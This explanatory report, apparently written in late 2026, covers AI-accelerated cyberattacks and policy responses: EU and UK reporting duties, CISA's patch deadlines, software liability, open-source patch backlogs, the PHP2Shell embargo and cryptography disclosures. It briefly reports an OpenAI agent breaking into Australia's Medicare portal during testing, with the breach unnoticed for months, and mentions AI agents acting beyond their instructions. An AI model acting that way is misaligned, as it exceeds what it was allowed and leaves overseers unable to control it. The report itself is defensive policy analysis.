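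To support his charge, Sacks would have to show that the rules would burden Anthropic's rivals more than safety requires, not just that Anthropic asked for them. The rules would most plausibly do this through fixed costs. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a figure invented for illustration, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, and one with $500 million would spend 4 per cent. A power to block training could also protect the leading companies if officials used it mainly against newcomers. The waiting period weakens the charge, because the company with the strongest model has the most to lose from leaving it idle.

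Congress could test both arguments by drafting a bill that pays the evaluators from public funds, exempts models with weak cyber abilities whatever their developer's size, and bars companies from choosing their own assessors. These provisions would keep the safety benefits while removing much of the advantage for incumbents. If Anthropic opposed them, Sacks's charge would be much more convincing.

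## What must software makers and essential services do?

Software makers and operators of essential services have growing legal duties to prevent, repair and report flaws. These duties help protect against attacks regardless of which AI model the attacker uses. Since September 2026, software makers selling in the EU have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From 7 December, US civilian agencies must deal with the most dangerous flaws in their systems within three days. The EU and US deadlines are both short by past standards, but an automated attack can be over in hours.

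### Products sold in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices. Makers must address security from planning and design through maintenance and handle vulnerabilities during the product's life, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*. Compliant products carry the CE mark. Some security-critical products also need an outside assessment before sale. National authorities enforce the rules, and the main duties start on 11 December 2027.

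Since 11 September 2026, the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* has required makers to report exploited flaws and severe incidents. Suppose the maker of Harrow Freight's document server learns at nine on a Monday morning that criminals are exploiting a flaw it has not fixed. It must send an early warning by nine on Tuesday and a full notification by nine on Thursday, then file a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The first two deadlines also apply to severe incidents, such as an intruder slipping malicious code into the product, but the maker then has a month to file the final report. Makers file everything through one online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency.

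Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a law firm's guide, says that a customer complaint or a media report starts the reporting period just as an internal investigation would. Makers do not have to search their old products for problems, but they must report a flaw in an unsupported product if they learn that attackers are exploiting it. Their duty to handle flaws ends with the support period, so owners of old products may be warned about a flaw without receiving a patch.

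The reporting duty also has a large gap because, according to TechTarget, it excludes flaws patched before anyone exploited them. In the original Harrow example, the patch came out before the gang had an exploit, so on this reading the maker would have nothing to report. The duty is most useful against zero-days and does little about known flaws, although the NCSC said in November that every weakness it had seen attackers exploit with AI agents was already known.

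A 24-hour deadline is long for zero-days, given that some ARTEX intrusions reached privileged access in less than three hours. If agents break into one company an hour through the same flaw, they will have broken into 24 by the time the maker's early warning is due and 72 by the full notification. The warning can still protect companies that have not yet been attacked, if the authorities pass it on quickly and explain what users can do without a patch, such as switching off the affected feature. A deadline of an hour or two would leave makers little time to confirm that an attack is real. The reports also need strong protection, because a spy who got into the platform could read about unfixed flaws.

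### Essential services in the EU

The EU's 2022 NIS2 directive puts duties on the organisations that use the software. It mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health, water, banking and digital services. A road haulier such as Harrow Freight would probably fall outside it.

Organisations covered by the EU's NIS2 Directive must assess their risks, plan for incidents, keep backups, control who can sign in and check their suppliers' security. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be held personally liable if the organisation breaks the rules. After a significant incident, the organisation must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. The maximum fine for the most important organisations is at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover,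 whichever is higher.

NIS2 does not set a fixed deadline for installing patches. More detailed EU rules for cloud companies, data centres and similar providers call for patches "within a reasonable time". A provider can skip a patch if installing it would do more harm than good, but it has to document why. This wording may age better than a fixed deadline, since the time considered reasonable can shrink as attacks speed up. But an operator may learn what its regulator considers reasonable only after a break-in.

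Companies that operate in both Britain and the EU also have to follow two overlapping sets of rules. *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze* (Flack, 2026) describes security chiefs trying to comply with both at once. During a fast attack, the staff filling in several forms may also be the ones trying to stop the intruder.

### Britain's unfinished bill

Britain still relies on 2018 regulations that put an earlier EU directive into British law. They cover energy, transport, water, health, digital infrastructure, online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add data centres and managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT). It would also give regulators stronger enforcement powers, as Foot Anstey's *Cyber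 Security & Resilience Bill* explains.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill would give organisations 24 hours to send a first notification to their regulator and the NCSC, and 72 hours to send a full report. They would have to report significant breaches of a system's security even if the service kept running. For example, a water company would have to report a serious intrusion into its control network even if the water supply was not interrupted.

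Digital service providers, managed service providers and data centres would also have to warn affected customers, but only after filing the full report. In an automated attack, a warning after three days may come too late. The ARTEX attack on a cloud backup service's customers, for example, soon spread to attempts on organisations downstream. Providers could send a short warning immediately and the details later.

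A warning also works only if customers believe it, and a genuine message asking them to change a password looks much like a fraudulent one. Business Quarter cites a survey in which 46 per cent of British adults had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. Exclaimer, the email company that published the survey, recommends agreeing on trusted channels beforehand.

On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government was considering several changes to the bill. The changes concerned how organisations could identify and report near misses, how to reduce risks from AI, and how investigators could learn from AI incidents. The AI risks include loss of control, in which an AI agent acts beyond its instructions.

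Near misses would be valuable evidence, since a failed attack can reveal a method before it works on someone else, but it is difficult to decide what should count as one. If 1,000 organisations each reported ten blocked automated attempts a day, regulators would receive 10,000 reports daily. A workable definition might cover only attackers who got past at least one important barrier, and agents that tried to leave their permitted systems. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks as saying that reporting must come with monitoring of what agents do as they run. Her company sells security products, but the point holds, because organisations cannot report within 24 hours what they have not noticed. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal during testing, the breach took months to come to light.

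The UK government tabled an amendment on AI incidents on 19 October, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. An investigator may well need a developer's records, as the Hugging Face case showed. But a power to inspect developers goes well beyond protecting power stations, and Parliament would have good reason to limit it to serious incidents affecting Britain.

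Other critics think the bill is too weak. A House of Lords committee found its security standards inadequate and wanted it to cover more organisations and regulators to have enough staff and money to enforce it (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). In August ministers also raised the possibility of banning purchases from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*).

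### Three days for American agencies

Section 2 of the White House order of 2 June gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives on defending civilian federal systems. It also directed the agency to expand AI-enabled defensive services and to help state and local authorities and operators of essential services get security tools. Separate clauses covered military and national security systems and set up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities.

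CISA took eight days. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaces a system based largely on severity scores with four questions about each flaw:

- Can anyone reach the affected system from the internet?
- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system or only part of it?

The answers put a flaw into one of four groups, with deadlines of 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade. The article *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), on the Taiwanese site iThome, describes two cases in the three-day group. In both, the system is exposed to the internet, attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and the exploit either can be fully automated or gives total control. Weekends count toward the deadline. Under the previous rules, agencies usually had 14 to 21 days to fix flaws under attack.

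Agencies must also check, at least for the most dangerous flaws, whether anyone broke in before the patch, because patching a flaw does not remove an intruder who has already used it.

The directive lets agencies postpone less urgent fixes so that they can make the most urgent ones faster. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency only 1 per cent of flaws fell into the three-day group, while 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade.

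Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet three-day deadlines, which he expects to be frequent. British experience gives his doubt some support. A central monitoring service helped cut the time to fix weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight, according to Muncaster, but that is still well over three days.

Even full compliance would leave agencies exposed for a time, because the deadline in these cases cannot start until someone has spotted an attack. Suppose a maker publishes a patch on day 0, attackers have an exploit on day 1, CISA lists the flaw on day 5 and an agency installs the patch on day 8. The agency is exposed for seven days, and the deadline covers only the last three. With a 14-day deadline it would have been exposed for 18 days, so the directive helps a lot. Cutting the deadline from three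 days to one would save only two more days, while noticing the attacks on day 1 would save four.

October's flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites, followed a similar course. The Next Web reported that emergency patches came out on 21 October. On 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies had until the 29th, eight days after the patches. It was unclear how many attacks had succeeded.

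CISA could close part of the gap by starting the three-day deadline when the patch is released, for any flaw in an exposed system that attackers could exploit automatically to gain total control. AI can quickly turn such a patch into an exploit, so waiting for proof of an attack lets attackers act first. The change would put more flaws under the three-day deadline, including some that nobody would ever have exploited.

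The directive binds only federal civilian agencies, but it is already reaching private companies:

- Agencies must review their contracts with companies that support or run their systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).
- FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December.
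- Insurers may adopt the three-day limit as a benchmark, according to Rosanes (2026), in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise*.

| Rule | Who must act | Deadline for reporting | Deadline for repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | 24 and 72 hours, then a final report | No fixed number of days |
| NIS2 | Essential services and other important organisations | 24 and 72 hours, then a final report | No fixed number of days |
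| UK bill | Essential services, digital and IT providers, data centres | 24 and 72 hours | No fixed number of days |
| CISA's directive | US civilian agencies | Not its subject | 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next upgrade |

### Systems that cannot stop for a patch

A hospital cannot restart a scanner during an examination, and a water company may need weeks to test a change to its pump controls. If either rushes to install a patch that turns out to be faulty, it may cause the kind of outage the patch was meant to prevent.

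CISA's directive lets agencies fix vulnerable equipment, disable it or take it off the internet, according to Satter (2026) in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*. Disconnecting a public web page is an inconvenience. Pumps can often keep running without the internet if staff can operate them on site, but a service that patients or customers reach online stops when it goes offline.

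Rules for essential services should set one deadline for reducing the danger from a vulnerability and a later one for installing the patch. Within hours, a water company could block outside connections to the vulnerable controls, turn off remote access and monitor the surrounding network. It could then test the patch and install it during planned maintenance. Each exception would need an end date and a named manager responsible, or temporary isolation would become an excuse never to patch.

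A company can isolate a controller within hours only if its staff already know where it is and what depends on it. CISA requires agencies to identify all their publicly exposed systems, and that requirement may matter as much as the three-day limit. Isolating equipment that its maker no longer supports is only a stopgap until the owner replaces it.

### Who pays for a flaw?

When the gang breaks into Harrow Freight through a flaw in the document server, Harrow and its insurer bear most of the cost. Software licences usually limit what a customer can recover from the maker. A maker with many vulnerable customers may lose some sales and its reputation, but it doesn't pay their ransoms or rebuild their systems.

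Liability would give software makers a financial reason to spend more on security. Suppose a maker could find a flaw before release for $500,000, and attacks exploiting it would cost customers $5 million. Finding the flaw would save money overall, but not for a maker that bears none of the loss. If the law made the maker pay even a fifth of the damage, $1 million, finding the flaw would save it money too.

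Britain has relied on voluntary codes for software makers. In its October 2026 budget, the government promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for breaches (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). It has not decided whether liability would mean lawsuits by victims, legal duties on makers or both. In the United States, the June executive order creates no new civil liability, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*.

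The EU has gone further for consumers with its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. People can claim for injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving that the maker was careless, and a missing security update can make a product defective. A company like Harrow cannot use the directive to recover its own losses.

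Harrow's case would be hard for any court to decide. The maker can argue that Harrow had 13 days to install the patch before the gang got in, but Harrow can answer that the flaw should never have been there and that monthly patching was normal.

AI weakens both arguments. It makes searching for flaws easier, so a maker that sold its product without searching looks more careless. It also makes exploits appear sooner, so a customer that patches once a month looks more careless too. If insurers adopt the three-day benchmark, they could refuse to pay Harrow, and the victim would bear even more of the cost of the maker's flaw than it does now.

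Makers also have a reasonable worry about unlimited liability, because no one can ship flawless software and a better model may find flaws next year that no tool could find at the time of sale. Unlimited liability could drive out small makers while large ones bought insurance and raised prices. A fairer rule would protect a maker that met a published testing standard, fixed reported flaws promptly and warned its users. The standard would have to account for vetted access, because a small company cannot be at fault for failing to use a model that the model's developer would not let it have.

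The strongest objection to liability concerns open-source authors, many of whom write code without pay and let anyone use it. A volunteer whose small library ends up in thousands of commercial products has no revenue to pay damages and no say in how companies use the code. If they faced lawsuits, many volunteers would stop publishing, and companies would lose both the code and the people who know how to repair it.

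The Cyber Resilience Act avoids most of this by putting the main duties on companies that sell products. It has lighter rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that support free software for commercial use. Stewards must report only to the extent that they are involved in developing a product, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* indicates that their duty begins later than the makers' did. The Act does not cover volunteers who publish code outside any commercial activity.

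Liability law could likewise make sellers liable for the free code in their products, since they can test it, insure against its flaws and pay someone to maintain it. A seller could also just forward every bug report to the volunteer who wrote the code and wait, so requesting a fix should not be enough to escape liability.

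## Can software be repaired as fast as AI finds its flaws?

AI now finds flaws much faster than people can repair them, especially in free software that volunteers maintain. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects, which had patched 629 of them. Companies and governments that use AI on their own code seem to do better, because they don't have to wait for outside maintainers to accept the fix.

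### Six steps to a repair

Suppose a researcher's AI finds a new flaw in the document server that Harrow Freight uses. Discovery is the first of six steps in fixing it, and Harrow remains vulnerable to the flaw until the last step is done.

| Step | What AI speeds up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Nearly all of it | Little, apart from paying for computing |
| Validation | Reproducing the fault | Experts' checks that it is real and serious |
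| Report to the maker | Writing the report | Reaching someone who has time to read it |
| Writing and testing a patch | First drafts and routine tests | Choosing a fix that doesn't break customers' systems |
| Release | Little | Preparing packages and agreeing on a date |
| Installation | Finding affected machines | Trials and downtime |

Nobody has timed all six steps across many flaws, so the table is a judgement based on the cases below.

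Maintainers need to validate each report because it is "a claim, not a verdict", according to the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026). A report may describe a serious flaw, a duplicate, a harmless bug or nothing at all. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, received five findings from Claude Mythos Preview. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that three were wrong, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

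By convention, researchers give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. If the maker releases a patch sooner, the researchers wait about 45 days after the release so that users can install it.

### More reports, no more repairs

Suppose a foundation that maintains several free programs receives 200 valid vulnerability reports a week, and its volunteers can handle 80. The backlog grows by 120 a week and reaches 1,080 after nine weeks. A new report that waits its turn will then wait 13.5 weeks, which is longer than a 90-day disclosure deadline. When the deadline passes, the researcher who reported the flaw must either publish it unpatched or keep quiet for longer.

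| Change | Reports coming in each week | Reports the volunteers can handle | Change in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 80 | +120 |
| A better model doubles discovery | 400 | 80 | +320 |
| Someone removes 60 duplicates | 140 | 80 | +60 |
| The foundation doubles its capacity | 200 | 160 | +40 |
| Duplicates removed and capacity doubled | 140 | 160 | −20 |

Finding more flaws does not by itself get more of them repaired. Sorting the reports by danger does help, even though the volunteers can still handle only 80 of the 200 they receive each week. If 40 of the 200 are dangerous and the volunteers pick at random, they will handle about 16 of the dangerous ones. If they start with the dangerous ones, they can handle all 40. But this works only if someone can reliably tell which reports are dangerous.

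### What Glasswing has repaired

Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's vetted-access programme, mostly search their own products for flaws. Anthropic searches open-source software and publishes a running count of the results on its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Step, up to 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
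| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it after that review | 1,862 |
| Anthropic reported it without that review | 3,225 |
| Maintainers patched it | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94 per cent of the candidates they reviewed, so false alarms are not the main obstacle. But they had reviewed only 17 per cent of all candidates, and fewer than a third of the confirmed flaws had reached maintainers through this route. Some of the rest were already known. Anthropic says many others are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them. Maintainers have published the 629 patches, but many users may not have installed them.

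Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, describes maintainers who were already facing a flood of poor AI-written reports, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only flaws that had already been patched, so the typical wait is probably longer.

At that point maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, or 14 per cent. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic answered that most of the reports were still within the 90-day window and that many more patches would follow. More did follow, but reports grew just as fast, and in November the patched share was 12 per cent. That figure covers flaws of every severity,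 so it isn't strictly comparable, but it gives no sign that maintainers are catching up.

Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, checked Anthropic's figures in September. The dashboard then showed 421 patched flaws, while Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, which may explain part of the gap. Between that check and 2 November, the dashboard gained 11,813 candidate flaws and 208 patches, or about 57 new candidates for every patch.

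The ledger also gives reason to doubt that AI can sort reports well. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. A volunteer who used Claude's ratings to choose what to fix first could therefore set aside few of them. VulnCheck benefits from this finding because it sells help with deciding which flaws to fix first, but anyone can check the ledger.

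Delay wastes effort too. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

### Owners who repair their own code

Organisations repair flaws faster when they find them in their own code. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic said the main reason was that companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The count doesn't measure how serious the flaws were.

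The British government has tried the same approach. Narayan told Parliament in October that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories (where developers keep a program's code) across 18 departments. The government extended the programme at once, but it did not say how many of the vulnerabilities it had fully repaired, how serious they were or how long the work took. The pilots therefore show that departments can run such searches on a large scale, but they are weaker evidence that departments can repair the flaws quickly.

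Machines could already draft patches before the current models appeared. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, the finalists' systems patched about four-fifths of the planted flaws they found. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11 of them. Afterwards, finalists released their systems as free software, and DARPA offered further prize money for using them in essential services.

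The contest's patching rate was far higher than Glasswing's 12 per cent, but the contest covered less of the repair process. A patch counted once it passed the organisers' tests, before any maintainer had to take long-term responsibility for it or organisations such as hospitals had to install it. The comparison suggests that, for many flaws, writing a fix is no longer the hardest part, and that the delay comes from getting people to review, accept and distribute it.

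### Gold Eagle

The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026 to coordinate this work across the United States. It is a clearinghouse where organisations compare the flaws they have found. The June executive order had directed agencies to set up such a clearinghouse to stop participants from scanning the same code twice, validate flaws, set priorities for repair and help distribute patches.

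The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run the project with AI companies, security companies, utilities and banks. Egypt Independent's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026), a CNN report, says that officials promised a team of government and industry engineers to sort and fix flaws but declined to name the companies involved. It describes some of these companies as open-source software partners, while Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions developers of open-source AI models. The difference matters because the volunteers who maintain ordinary open-source software have the longest backlogs and most need the engineers.

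Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Analysts immediately asked whether it could get flaws fixed as well as found (Hsiao, *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap*, 2026). A month later, experts said that the government's promises were overblown, but that the project could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

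That verdict on its design seems fair. In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a Gold Eagle tool that spots duplicate reports and helps with validation (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). In the example above, removing 60 duplicates a week halved the backlog's growth but did not stop it.

There appear to be no public figures yet on how many flaws Gold Eagle has helped repair. The most useful measure would be the median time from report to patch, compared with similar flaws that did not go through the clearinghouse. A count of flaws received would be of little use, since it would rise even if nobody fixed any.

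The CVE list, the public catalogue of known flaws, is also under strain as entries surge. CISA published a plan in September to improve the list's quality, but experts objected that it did not address software identifiers (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). A company's tools use these identifiers to match an entry to the company's machines, so poor identifiers slow the installation of available patches.

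### A store of unpatched flaws

Like the EU's reporting platform, a clearinghouse is a target for spies because it has to hold details of unfixed flaws. SC Media reported that the administration had not explained how Gold Eagle would protect sensitive data. The backlog increases the risk, because the longer repairs take, the more details there are to steal.

Large collections of unreported flaws are a danger even without a clearinghouse. Anthropic already holds thousands of confirmed flaws that it has not reported, and other developers with strong models may hold similar collections. Without a central record, several companies can also report the same flaw to the same exhausted volunteer maintainer.

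A sensible clearinghouse would store as little information as possible. To spot duplicates, it mainly needs the product, the version and the affected part of the code. The finder and the software's maker can keep the working exploit. The operator can record who views each entry and delete it once users have had time to install the patch.

As another partial safeguard, Anthropic's ledger shows a hash for each unpublished flaw, which is a string of characters computed from the flaw's details without revealing them. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company has not changed its account. A hash cannot identify duplicates, however, because two people who describe the same flaw in different words get different hashes.

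The NSA's part in Gold Eagle raises a separate concern because the agency can use unpatched flaws for spying. A published rule requiring every validated flaw to be reported to the software's maker within a fixed number of days would reassure companies more than a general promise of confidentiality.

### PHP: the news came before the patches

The PHP emergency of October 2026 shows how repair can fail both in writing a patch and in releasing it. Two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Security researchers reported them after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. But a PHP developer had noticed one of the flaws two years earlier.

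*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) describes the PHP Foundation's account of the delay. In 2024 someone suggested that the flaw might be exploitable, but nobody found a way to exploit it, and clearer problems took priority. The security team drafted several repairs. One would have broken existing programs, another risked letting attackers knock servers offline, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of add-ons. The small team worked by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

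Once the patches were ready, the Foundation planned to release them on 22 October, under an embargo that required silence until then. On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. About five hours later Calif, a firm that had reported the flaws, mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The Foundation moved the release up to 21 October. It did not publish at once because the distributors who package PHP for users were not ready, and many users would have had no easy way to update.

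The leak alarmed website owners but left them not knowing what to do. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) reports that the rumours were right about the severity of the danger but wrong about most of the practical details. People shared one setting as the fix and never mentioned the stopgap that worked. In August, the PHP Foundation had advised maintainers to announce only the date of a coming security release, not the component or versions. This gives owners time to prepare their staff and attackers little information they can use.

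The software company Chainguard shipped fixes early, and the PHP Foundation complained that this broke a security embargo, according to Gooding's *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (2026). Chainguard's chief executive pointed to reports that attacks had begun. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before PHP's patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). But Barnes, in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026), argues that the reports of early attacks do not hold up and that Chainguard was wrong to ship early.

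If the reports were right, keeping the flaw secret helped an attacker who already knew about it. If they were wrong, Chainguard protected its own customers but gave attackers an early look at the fix, which they could use against everyone else. Participants in an embargo should therefore agree beforehand on who judges such evidence and what would trigger an early release.

Embargoes also get harder to keep as more organisations need to prepare. If 40 organisations know about a flaw and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in any week, the chance of a leak is about 33 per cent in one week and 55 per cent in two. Telling many organisations in advance therefore helps get fixes installed only if the embargo is short.

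*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempts at mass exploitation began soon after the release and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. InfoQ reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell that it had installed. A faster patch would not have helped them find out whether they ran PHP or confirm that the update had installed.

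### Paying for repair

A developer noticed the 2024 flaw while fixing a finding from PHP's first outside security audit, which Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency had commissioned with public money. The audit, described in the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), had a budget that covered only the most critical parts of the code, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*. The Foundation partly blames the long delay after the flaw's discovery on the security team's lack of resources, and it wants the companies that run on PHP to pay for security.

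Funders often pay for finding flaws and leave the repairs to volunteers. The June executive order told officials to look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities, but included no similar provision for the people who fix them. Anthropic has begun to correct this in its own programme. It is working with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort reports, and said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches.

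Hiring enough maintainers need not be expensive. If one paid maintainer can deal with four reports a week, the foundation in the earlier example needs 30 more people to handle all 200, which would cost $4.5 million a year at $150,000 each. Credits for AI models are a poor substitute for paid maintainers, because a maintainer still has to review whatever the model writes. Paying by the patch would be a mistake, since it would reward many trivial fixes over one difficult repair.

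More money would not have solved all of PHP's problems, because every proposed fix had real drawbacks and the team had no quick way to choose among them. Funders could reasonably ask a project to name someone who can decide when the team cannot reach consensus.

### Cryptography: a warning without the details

Flaws in mathematics take far longer to repair than flaws in a single program. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

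Owners have to replace the affected algorithms because no patch can correct the mathematics. The recommended replacement is post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards designed to resist future quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the US versions of these standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

The method stayed secret, but the news came out in pieces. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, trace the confusion through the week:

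- On Monday, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, which had nothing to do with the secret findings.
- On Wednesday, the NSA called for an immediate speed-up of the move to those same standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies.
- Also on Wednesday, US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".
- On Saturday, the companies and the government issued coordinated statements to calm people down.

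Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the findings, told people to assume they affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families of public-key encryption (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard. Bitcoin's price fell sharply. Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the lack of detail led to speculation. Neither the companies nor the government has said whether the findings weaken the affected algorithms or break them.

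Officials were right to withhold the method, because defenders can replace an algorithm without knowing how to attack it, while attackers would gain a great deal from the details. Their failure to give any clear account of the danger was harder to justify. A few sentences about its severity and which standards were safe did most to reassure people on Saturday, and officials could have included them in Wednesday's warning. The arguments for and against naming the algorithms are more evenly balanced. Naming them would help owners decide what to replace first, but it would also show other researchers where to look.

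Telling the government first let officials prepare advice before the public knew. It also gave the NSA early knowledge of weaknesses it could use to read other countries' messages. Allies depend on the same algorithms, and Britain's cyber agency confirmed the discovery only after the NSA's announcement. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so others may well do so too, and relying on long secrecy would have been unwise.

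Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027 instead of several years from now. Organisations with fewer engineers will need longer. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and new encryption adopted next year won't protect hospital records that someone copies this year.

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the best measure of readiness as agility, the ability to change algorithms quickly, rather than trust in any one algorithm. An organisation that can swap algorithms through a routine update can also respond if Monday's theoretical attack on the new standards ever becomes practical.

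## Who protects organisations that cannot protect themselves?

Small hospitals, water companies and local councils rely on outside help, and much of that help is voluntary, understaffed or still being planned. Britain is funding a national AI defence, but its most ambitious parts do not exist yet. The United States has given new duties to a cyber agency that has lost about a third of its staff. For the next year or two, shared monitoring and good backups will probably protect these organisations better than any new AI system.

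### A hospital with two IT staff

Alder Valley, an invented rural hospital in the United States, has 40 beds and two IT employees. They spend their days on passwords, printers and patient records, and neither works at night. One scanner runs on software its maker no longer supports. An attack as fast as the fastest ARTEX intrusions could start at midnight and be over before either employee arrives.

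Access to a stronger model would not help Alder Valley much. The hospital could apply for Anthropic's lowest vetted tier, but it would have to describe its security work, and it does hardly any. Even if the model found a flaw in the scanner, the hospital could not repair the maker's software.

In a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak expect hospitals, utilities, municipalities and small operators to be the most vulnerable to attacks by AI agents. These organisations often have fewer technical resources, fewer spare systems and less capacity to handle incidents. Csernatoni and Pawlak want them to receive targeted support in addition to general legal duties. Fining an organisation such as Alder Valley, which has two IT employees, would not give it more staff.

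Old equipment is a problem for large organisations too. In January the British government estimated that 28 per cent of its technology was outdated and highly vulnerable, according to the consultancy Talan (2026). It also admitted that it could not carry out its plan to make its departments resilient to known attack methods by 2030.

### What money can buy soon

Watching a network around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people working 35 hours each. At $100,000 a person, that would cost Alder Valley $500,000 a year. If 50 hospitals shared a team of 25, each would pay $50,000. Sharing works because most hospitals have no incident on most nights. Automated attacks make that less reliable, because a gang's AI agents could enter 20 of the hospitals in one night, with only about five analysts on duty.

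The times in the table are rough judgements.

| Protection | Time needed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outside monitoring | Weeks to months | Nobody at the hospital can act on an alert at night |
| Backups | Weeks to months | Staff never practise restoring them |
| A contract with an incident-response firm | Weeks | The firm has too many clients in trouble at once |
| Replacing scanners or pump controls | Years | Money runs out, or the new equipment ages too |
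| Training specialists | Years | They leave for better-paid jobs |
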